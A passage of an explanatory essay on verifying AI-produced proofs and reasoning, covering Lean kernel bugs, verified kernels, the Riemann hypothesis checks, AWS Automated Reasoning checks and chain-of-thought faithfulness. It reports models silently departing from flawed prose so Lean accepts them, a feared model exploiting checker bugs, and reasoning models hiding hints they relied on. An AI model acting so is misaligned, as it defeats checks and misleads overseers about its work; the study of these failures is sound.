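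A false statement does limited damage, because a sound checker won't accept any proof of it. A misstatement that is true and easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone correctly excluded zeros but wrote "for some n of at least 3" instead of "for every n of at least 3". Fermat proved the case n = 4, so this statement is true and has a short proof. Lean would accept that proof even if the result were named Fermat's Last Theorem.

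Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 (13%) where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers and never claimed that it always covered the main result. Buzzard has the impression that some of the formalizations were still incomplete on the day of the release.

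People also overstate what their own code proves. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes applying Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the website's articles. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements in the articles claimed more than the files proved.

### The definitions behind a statement

A short statement can depend on a lot of code, because every term in it needs a definition. Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups takes a few lines, but its file imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines affect the theorem's meaning. They include definitions of all the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't have. He hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

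Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, but much weaker evidence that every group on it belongs there. If a wrong definition left a real simple group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and the code couldn't prove it. But if a definition were too loose and let in groups that don't belong, the same claim would be easier to prove.

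A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof, so the classification isn't an extreme case.

People can test a definition instead of just reading it. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, recommends proving theorems that only the intended object satisfies, an approach from the Liquid Tensor Experiment. For the Riemann zeta function, two theorems are nearly enough. The first is that ζ(s) equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and the second is that ζ is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1. Together they determine the function everywhere except at s = 1. A model can write the proofs of such theorems, so a person has to read only their statements.

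### Compiling the code and comparing the statements

Compiling a proof mostly requires a large enough computer. When Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he told the company that he couldn't make claims about the code until he had seen it compile. He ran it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files. Code can also stop compiling as Lean changes. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer worked with the newest release.

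Code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. The author may have left a "sorry" in it or added an axiom that assumes the conclusion, though Lean's list of axioms exposes both. Rute points out that code can also change the meaning of notation, which is harder to notice. If a file redefined ≠ as a relation that always holds, the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem would look the same on the screen but be easy to prove.

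The remedy is to restate the theorem in a small, separate file that imports only trusted definitions, with the placeholder "sorry" instead of a proof. A program such as Lean's comparator then checks that the theorem in the large project matches it, including the definitions it depends on. The program compares the terms that the kernel uses, so misleading notation doesn't affect the result. A person has to read the small file but can ignore the notation and intermediate definitions in the large project.

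### A checked theorem beside an unchecked paper

Even if the code passes all these tests, it may not support the written proof that came with it. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The wrong proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1, but this product is −1. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

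Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was right. The usual procedure makes this mistake likely, because the model revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't check whether the code still follows the prose. If the prose contains a real error, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One estimate in the written proof controls a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. For another estimate, the code proves a different bound by a different method.

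They accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Their point matters most to someone who wants to reuse part of the paper, because a mathematician who cites the stronger estimate is relying on prose that Lean hasn't checked. DeDeo and Duede raised the same difficulty about Euclid's theorem.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is determining whether any given program will ever stop. That result rules out a method that works on every possible text, but it has little bearing on how hard it is to compare one paper with its code. They made that comparison for the two estimates, though they found it very time-consuming.

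### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel is a program, so it can have bugs, and a bug may let it accept a false proof. Models have become good at finding these bugs. People used AI to find seven in Rocq in March 2026, and others in Lean that summer.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add 1 when it's odd, you always reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's code exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and neither he nor anyone else has found a counterexample.

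de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, says that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. This was worse than one false theorem, since any statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour. De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic, and says that it couldn't come up in ordinary Lean code.

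The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but Kumar's copy was a week old and had a different one, which its developer had just fixed. The false proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda's bug. The release notes for Lean (2026) therefore recommend that anyone who may receive malicious proofs update nanoda too.

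Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, says in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he doesn't know of a single case where an independent checker caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. He compares storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that it doesn't start when the first one breaks down.

Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The AI found several more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had tried to pass off a false theorem with these bugs, so Paulson's claim may still be literally true. But the bugs show that a second kernel can stop errors that the first would let through.

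Paulson's solution is to put less in the kernel. Isabelle and the HOL family of proof assistants start from a few basic principles and build everything else from them by proof, including recursive functions and data structures. A mistake in that construction can't make the system contradictory, because the kernel still checks every step. Lean and Rocq build more of these features into the kernel, where a mistake can make the system contradictory. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though fewer than some other systems. Lean's developers seem to accept part of the criticism, since they are working on simpler kernels.

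Another fear is that a model asked for a difficult proof might secretly look for a bug in the checker's kernel instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he hasn't seen an AI agent try this without being explicitly told to. A checker that can't be fooled would remove the worry whatever the model tries.

### A checker with a soundness proof

Joachim Breitner works at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. In July 2026 he started building a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. He then turned to con-leche, a checker proved once and for all never to accept a contradiction. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision.

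The proof interprets Lean's logic in set theory. Every type corresponds to a set, and every term of that type to a member of the set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of one, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible. This argument covers every proof con-leche could accept, including proofs designed to fool it.

A computer-checked proof still depends on some assumptions. The first is that set theory is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so any proof that set theory is consistent has to rely on assumptions from outside it. Most mathematicians already assume set theory is consistent, and a contradiction in it would threaten far more than Lean.

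Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof. This looks circular, because a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. But the proof would have had to rely on such a bug to pass, and people can also check it with other kernels.

The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have a bug. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that the compilers for both languages contain the same bug, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against compiler bugs.

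Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executing about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Lean now includes con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and another independent kernel called lean4lean, and a single command runs them all. This approach doesn't yet work for the largest proposed projects, which would exceed a billion lines. De Moura says these projects will need checkers that can process changes without starting over.

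### The Riemann hypothesis, check by check

The biggest test of these tools came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, with no written version. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria.

The statement was the easiest part for people to trust, because it was already in Mathlib and experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed it. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, and the statement is that every complex number s that meets the first three conditions below also meets the last.

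| In Lean | In English |
| --- | --- |
| riemannZeta s = 0 | The zeta function is zero at s |
| ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1) | s isn't −2, −4, −6 or any other negative even number |
| s ≠ 1 | s isn't 1 |
| s.re = 1 / 2 | The real part of s is ½ |

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what each condition does. Without the second row, the statement would be false, because the zeta function is zero at −2 and the real part of −2 isn't ½. The third row is needed because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, while in ordinary mathematics the zeta function has no value at 1. Mathlib's construction involves 1/0 at that point, which Lean defines as 0, so the zeta function gets a value of about −0.977 there.

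Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that the first announced version of the formal statement didn't exclude s = 1. If the artificial value there had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false. Since the value isn't 0, excluding s = 1 turned out to be unnecessary, and Lean can prove the two versions equivalent. But someone had to know both number theory and Lean's conventions to notice the possible problem.

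Alpöge's release also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. Mathlib had no vetted version of those statements, so readers have to check the ones in the release. Two of them require the real part of s to be strictly greater than 0. Artificial Wasteland shows that both would be false if they also allowed it to equal 0, because some L-functions have zeros where the real part is 0. Including the list of axioms, a person has to read 24 lines.

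Machines did the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published most of his results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) by the evening of the release. The table combines his results with those in the communities' statement.

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Compilation | All 175,187 modules (files of code) compiled without errors |
| Axioms | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
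| Comparison with Mathlib's statement | Two independent programs confirmed the match |
| Lean's own kernel | Accepted every module |
| nanoda | Accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | Accepted the whole proof in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted every module, though five needed a higher limit on computing steps |
| con-ron | Accepted the proof |

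The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time didn't support one of the proof's definitions, so they neither accepted nor rejected the proof. A newer version of con-leche accepted it. Several of the kernels read an exported copy of the proof, which takes up about 62 GB and contains no code that could run and interfere with the checks.

Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same export. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on the university's servers, starting from the archive Alpöge had published. The checks finished on November 21 with no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

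Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter version. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines in 794 modules, less than 1/200 the length of the original. It proves five theorems worded the same as Alpöge's. On November 26, Lean's comparator and six kernel programs accepted it in a five-hour run.

The two versions have the same wording but could still differ slightly in meaning, because they use different releases of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions were the same but some of the definitions they rely on had changed, and he hadn't formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. The doubt is small because Mathlib's maintainers review its changes, but a person reading only the 24 lines would miss it.

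Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. That is nearly right, if we also assume that set theory is consistent and the theorem is stated correctly. The Collatz episode shows that two kernels can fail together when a proof exploits a different bug in each. Here a flawed proof would have had to get past several kernels, including two with soundness proofs, and the shorter version would have had to get past them too.

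### Correct but not yet understood

Mathematicians can now be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why. Torres reports that Alpöge didn't publish a written proof because the drafts were more than 250,000 pages long. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Scott Aaronson expects the proof to stand, but says mathematicians won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean and will need years to distill the ideas.

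The complaint is serious because mathematicians wanted a proof of the hypothesis mostly for the new methods they expected it to contain. Few doubted that the hypothesis was true. Williams says the code is so long and rough that no one can yet tell whether it offers ideas that could be useful elsewhere. In this respect the code resembles Yehuda Rav's oracle, which gives verdicts without proofs.

Unlike the oracle, the code contains the whole argument, so people can study it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results announced that day by how "digested", or well understood, they are. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, is human-readable. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is technically readable and has a fairly clear strategy, but still needs a proper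 write-up. The Riemann proof is the least digested. Tao expects it to take some time to digest, but notes that mathematicians can at least ask its human author.

A formal proof can help with that work. Readers of Masullo's 940-page draft had to look for errors while trying to follow the ideas, whereas readers of Alpöge's code know that every step is valid. They can also simplify the argument safely, because the checker will reject any change that breaks it. The 76,000-line version shows how much simplification was possible, though at 40 lines a page it would still fill 1,900 pages. Shorter code isn't always clearer. The "readable" edition of Sernau's version is about four times as long as the compact one.

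Lean can also check parts of an argument separately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and identifies one estimate, about sums over prime numbers, as the source of the difficulty. Lean has checked the rest of the argument, which assumes this estimate and deduces the hypothesis from it. A reader can therefore learn how the estimate leads to the hypothesis before studying the proof of the estimate.

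A prose explanation of a computer-checked proof has the same checking problems as other prose. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a 265-page guide to the argument for the zeta function. The guide, which Rubinstein calls a work in progress, reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't prove any of them outright. The Lean proof doesn't have these gaps, but anyone who learns the argument from the guide still has to judge whether the guide describes the code correctly.

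### Whether people need to read only the statement

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that people can oversee very long arguments by checking only the short statement being proved. Most readers can understand the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem but not its proof. If Lean checks the proof, a person has to confirm only that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Miranda adds that this includes checking the definitions and assumptions, and that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

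The Riemann hypothesis is close to an ideal case for this view. People had to read 24 lines instead of 17 million, and experts had already checked the most important line. Most of the other checks needed only computing time and care, so a nonspecialist with a large enough machine could repeat them.

A computer-checked proof saves people less reading when the definitions are new. For the classification of finite simple groups, the statement and its definitions run to 5,600 lines, and the reader must know both Lean and the sporadic groups. That is still far less than 15,000 pages of proof, but nobody can safely skip it, since Bai and colleagues' reviewers found mismatched statements in projects that had all compiled.

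Miranda's claim also holds only for the formal theorem. Anyone who relies on an estimate in the middle of a paper, or on the paper's explanation of why the theorem is true, has to check that part separately. A person also has to read the formal statement, because for about 38 of OpenAI's theorems, every kernel could accept the code without checking the paper's main result.

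## Reasoning outside mathematics

Lean could settle the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians already agreed on the axioms and the definition of the zeta function. Lawyers, doctors and policy advisers rarely start with that much agreement.

Reasoning outside mathematics is hard to check partly because of its premises. Some premises require observation, so someone has to examine a patient to find out whether they have a bacterial infection. People who have the same facts still disagree about other premises, such as how much a government should spend to save a life. A solver can work out what follows from either kind of premise, but it can't supply the premise.

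Many terms also have no exact boundary. Drivers have a legal duty to take reasonable care, but no list of conditions settles what counts as reasonable in every case. Anyone who turns "reasonable care" into a predicate has to decide the borderline cases in advance or leave them for a person to judge later.

A lot of inference is also probabilistic. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but is also positive for 9% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 9 sick ones and 89 healthy ones test positive, so a positive result means a 9% chance of disease. But if the patient came in with symptoms, and 30% of patients with those symptoms have the disease, the same result means an 81% chance. Lean could check both calculations, but deciding which one applies requires knowing whether the patient had symptoms.

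### A rule with exceptions

In the medical example, learning about the symptoms changes the conclusion without exposing any mistake in the first calculation. Philosophers call reasoning defeasible if new information can overturn its conclusion. An, Bayless and colleagues describe a small legal example from Ryanair's refund policy in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The policy begins with a general rule that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers the airline refused to let board.

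Suppose a passenger called Ana didn't travel, and her flight operated. A direct translation into classical logic gives these premises:

| In English | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone who doesn't travel on a flight that operated gets no refund | ∀x (Operated(x) ∧ ¬Travelled(x) → ¬Refund(x)) |
| Anyone the airline refuses to board gets a refund | ∀x (Refused(x) → Refund(x)) |
| Ana's flight operated | Operated(ana) |
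| Ana didn't travel | ¬Travelled(ana) |

The first rule gives ¬Refund(ana). If we then add the fact that the airline refused to let her board, Refused(ana), the second rule gives Refund(ana). The earlier conclusion still follows, so the premises now contradict each other and entail every statement.

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. The conclusion is true in every case where the original premises hold, and an extra premise can only rule out some of those cases.

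One way to remove the contradiction is to write the exception into the first rule, so that the rule applies only to passengers whom the airline didn't refuse. But then nobody can conclude that Ana gets no refund without first proving that the airline didn't refuse her and that no other exception applies. In medicine, the list of possible exceptions may be endless.

Raymond Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1980) introduced a different kind of rule for such cases. The default version of the first rule is:

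Operated(x) ∧ ¬Travelled(x) : ¬Refund(x) / ¬Refund(x)

The part before the colon must already be established. The part between the colon and the slash must be consistent with everything else we accept, and the part after the slash is the conclusion. So if Ana didn't travel and nothing implies that she gets a refund, we conclude that she doesn't. Once we add Refused(ana), the second rule implies that she gets a refund, so the default no longer applies.

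Defaults make steps harder to check. A program can check a use of modus ponens by looking only at the lines the step cites, but to check a default, it has to confirm that the statements we accept don't together imply the opposite. No program can always do that in first-order logic, because it would have to confirm that a formula has no proof. A solver can do it for a refund policy with a fixed list of simple conditions.

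Defaults can also conflict. Suppose patients with a certain infection normally get a certain antibiotic, and patients with kidney disease normally don't. For a patient with both, applying either default blocks the other. Reiter's logic permits either set of conclusions, so someone with medical knowledge has to decide which default takes priority.

### Toulmin's model of argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought logicians were wrong to take mathematics as the standard for all arguments. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he used legal argument as his model instead and divided an argument into six parts.

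| Part | In Ana's case |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Ana gets no refund |
| Data | Her flight operated and she didn't travel |
| Warrant | Passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund |
| Backing | The airline's published terms |
| Qualifier | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | Unless the airline refused to let her board |

Like an inference rule, the warrant permits the step from the data to the claim. But this warrant is about refunds, not the form of the sentences. What counts as good backing for a warrant depends on the field. A lawyer might cite a statute, and a doctor might cite a clinical trial. A reader checks the argument by asking whether the warrant has good backing and whether any rebuttal applies.

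As a logician can point out, the warrant is just an unstated premise, and adding it makes the argument valid. The dispute then moves to whether that premise is true. Toulmin's model is more useful for finding out what to investigate, but it doesn't give two people who disagree about the backing a way to settle their disagreement.

### Rules that are already written down

Formal checking works best where an institution has written down its rules and has the authority to interpret them. In 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS) released Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares a chatbot's answers with a policy document.

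A language model first translates the document, passage by passage, into variables and rules for an SMT solver. People can then inspect, test and correct the rules. When the chatbot answers a customer, models make three separate translations of the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, and the solver tests whether the translations agree. If they do, it returns one of these verdicts:

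| Verdict | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Valid | The rules and premises entail the conclusion |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the conclusion |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules |

An and colleagues, who mostly work at AWS, give the example of a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough, and the chatbot wrongly says no. With the 40% discount, the total is $35.75, but visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off, but with $15 of credits the total is still lower, at $35.34. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable", while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both accepted the chatbot's answer.

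AWS advertised the service in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) without defining verification accuracy. In *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026), it claimed up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". An and colleagues report a similar figure, 99.4%, for what they call soundness, which they define as the share of all decisions that were not false acceptances. By this measure, a checker that rejected every answer would score 100%.

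They tested the service on 563 questions with answers, three times each:

| | Approved | Not approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers (558) | 10 | 548 |

The service wrongly accepted only 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, but it approved just 14.9% of the valid answers. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of verdicts that were right, was 42.4%. For a customer who receives an approved answer, the more relevant figure is the share of approvals that were wrong, which was 10 of 179, or 5.6%.

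An and colleagues argue that the low approval rate is acceptable because a chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to a person. That is reasonable for a business that could face legal trouble over a wrong answer, but the 99% figure still doesn't describe well how reliably the service detects correct responses.

The solver alone also gave little advantage in this test. A unanimous panel of three language-model judges approved 366 valid answers and wrongly approved 30 others. With a single translation, Amazon's system approved 317 valid answers and wrongly approved 27 others, almost the same ratio. Its false acceptances fell to 10 when all three translations had to agree.

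These results came from rules that nobody had corrected. After people spent several hours correcting the rules for the Ryanair policy, the service approved 20 of the 44 valid answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 invalid ones, down from two. The people making the corrections had already seen about two thirds of these tests, so the improvement might be smaller on new questions.

One problem was that the model had left out the exceptions when it translated the rule about passengers who didn't travel. As a result, when a chatbot correctly said that a passenger in Ana's position could get a refund, the service returned "impossible". Other problems needed a decision from the airline. For example, the policy offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travel anyway can claim one.

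Even a correct set of rules covers only what its variables describe. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may mark the claim as valid.

Other systems also approve little of what they check, as Feng and colleagues found with VeriCoT on tax law. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling used GPT-4 on logic puzzles from law-school admission tests, and their system verified GPT-4's answers to 21.7% of the puzzles. All of those answers matched the answer key after the researchers corrected mistakes in it.

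Raza and Milic-Frayling's method tests each translated rule on concrete cases. In one puzzle, Stacy doesn't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. If the translation applies this rule to only some type of machine instead of every type, it still allows both of them to repair televisions, and the solver detects the mistake. They add that no such test can formally guarantee that a translation is correct, because natural language is informal and often ambiguous.

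### Certifying reasoning one change at a time

Most expert reasoning has no set of rules to check it against. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes a system meant to check such reasoning without translating it into logic. One model solves a problem, and another rewrites the solution as a series of states. Each state lists what the argument has established so far and what is still to be found.

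Theoria requires a justification for every change from one state to the next, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Other models judge whether the justification accounts for the whole change. For example, a computation can justify going from 2x + 3 = 7 to x = 2, but it can justify dividing both sides of an equation by y only if an earlier state establishes that y isn't 0. If every change passes, Theoria certifies the answer. Otherwise it attempts a limited number of repairs, and if they fail, it declines to certify the answer.

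The format is meant to expose hidden premises, which lay readers of moral arguments tend to miss. Saldivar and Slivinski tested it on 95 machine-written proofs, each with one planted error. GPT-5.5 caught 29 of 32 hidden premises when it judged the changes one at a time, compared with 20 when it judged each proof as a whole. The format made no difference for arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems.

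In the main test, Theoria attempted 185 problems from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. It certified 105 answers, and 96 of them (91.4%) matched the answer key.

| Subject | Certified | Correct under strict grading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 73 | 68 |
| Humanities and social science | 9 | 9 |
| Computer science and AI | 9 | 8 |
| Physics | 5 | 4 |
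| Biology and medicine | 3 | 3 |
| Engineering | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 5 | 4 |

Outside mathematics, 28 of 32 certified answers were correct. Three answers in biology and medicine are far too few to show whether the method works there. The questions also have definite answers, which many disputes in law and policy lack.

Two language models graded the answers and agreed on 184 of the 185 problems. But they compared only the final answers with the key, so a certified argument with an invalid step and a correct answer would count as a success. Saldivar and Slivinski also report a "favorable" score of 105 out of 105, which treats all nine mismatches as defensible. Their own panel of four models doesn't support that score, since it consistently rated Theoria's answer better in two cases and the key's better in one, and left six unresolved.

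Theoria was no better than simpler judges at choosing which answers to trust. Two models each gave every answer a single confidence score, and of the 105 answers each model scored highest, 97 were correct for one and 98 for the other. Theoria's advantage is that its format lets a person see which step to dispute. The methods also made different mistakes. When Saldivar and Slivinski counted only the answers that both Theoria and one of these judges approved, 95% to 96% were correct, but this left only 77 to 86 answers.

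Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that their three kinds of justification fit statistical reasoning and experimental science poorly. On a second set of questions, Theoria certified all 7 answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. They suggest adding justifications for measurements, statistical inferences and modeling assumptions. These would show where an argument relies on a measurement, but someone would still have to check that the measurement was right.

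### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want proofs about what AI systems do in the world as well as about what they write. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't.

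They argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions may change. For example, a million miles of safe driving is weaker evidence that a driverless car is safe if other drivers later become more aggressive around it. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

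A safety proof of this kind is a valid argument with the world model among its premises. If the world model is wrong, the argument is unsound and the system may be unsafe.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can model the most serious threats well enough for formal verification. He illustrates what verification can do with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers formally checked the onboard software for certain bugs, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

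Dalrymple and colleagues hoped for guarantees about machines that make DNA. Dickson replies that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered only 20 minutes in one very simple cell. Even with a perfect proof, the owner of a DNA machine would need to know that the proof describes their actual machine.

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature, and that may be enough for the proof. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could get the virus into a human cell, without simulating the body. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It also relies on a model of how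 proteins interact, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that biology is far too poorly understood for such proposals.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's coauthors, defended a narrower goal in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would list the DNA sequences that are safe to make, and the proof would only have to show that a DNA synthesis machine makes nothing else. This reduces the problem to checking a written rule, which is much more realistic. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof would still have to match the physical machine.

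Ammann also proposes monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a safer backup if the observations don't fit the world model. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said a real guarantee would make it pointless. This is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", though engineers can have good reasons to use both a proof and a monitor.

The two sides disagree less about chatbots. Ammann thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

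Ammann now directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. In May 2026, Ammann set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The plan moves £18 million from machine learning to verification tools and starts with cybersecurity. The stated reasons are that AI has advanced faster than expected and that international agreement on such safeguards has become less likely. The change also brings the program closer to software, where Dickson thought formal verification already worked.

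On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions. A separate team will then try to break the software. Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort checking specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. The plan's open problems also include Dickson's question about the DNA machine, which is how someone who receives a proof can know that it describes the system in front of them.

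## Checking the model's computation instead of its text

A valid argument supports its conclusion however its author came up with it. But people also read a model's reasoning to decide whether to trust its other answers. A teacher who reads a student's working on three problems learns something about how the student will do on a fourth, as long as the student used that working to get the answers. If a language model got its answers some other way, three flawless arguments are poor evidence that it will get a fourth problem right.

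*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* mentions an example in which researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while another worked out the final digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the digits in columns and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but the network hadn't used it.

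### Planting a hint

To test whether written reasoning is faithful, researchers most commonly ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a complete account of the reasoning should mention the hint.

In an early test in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct answer to every example question was in the same position. The models often picked that position for the new question, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern, and some justified wrong answers in detail.

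In 2025 Anthropic tested newer models, which reason at length before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model wrote that it saw no hint, although its answer relied on one.

A reader can't always notice such cases by looking for faulty reasoning, because an explanation can leave out the hint and still be logically correct. *Correct but Incomplete*, by Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie, tested six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by putting the correct answer into the prompt as a user's guess. It examined 180 cases, 30 from each model, in which the answer then went from wrong to right. The explanations left out the guess in 173 cases (90% to 100%, depending on the model), and 87 of those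 173 explanations gave a valid derivation (36% to 59%, depending on the model).

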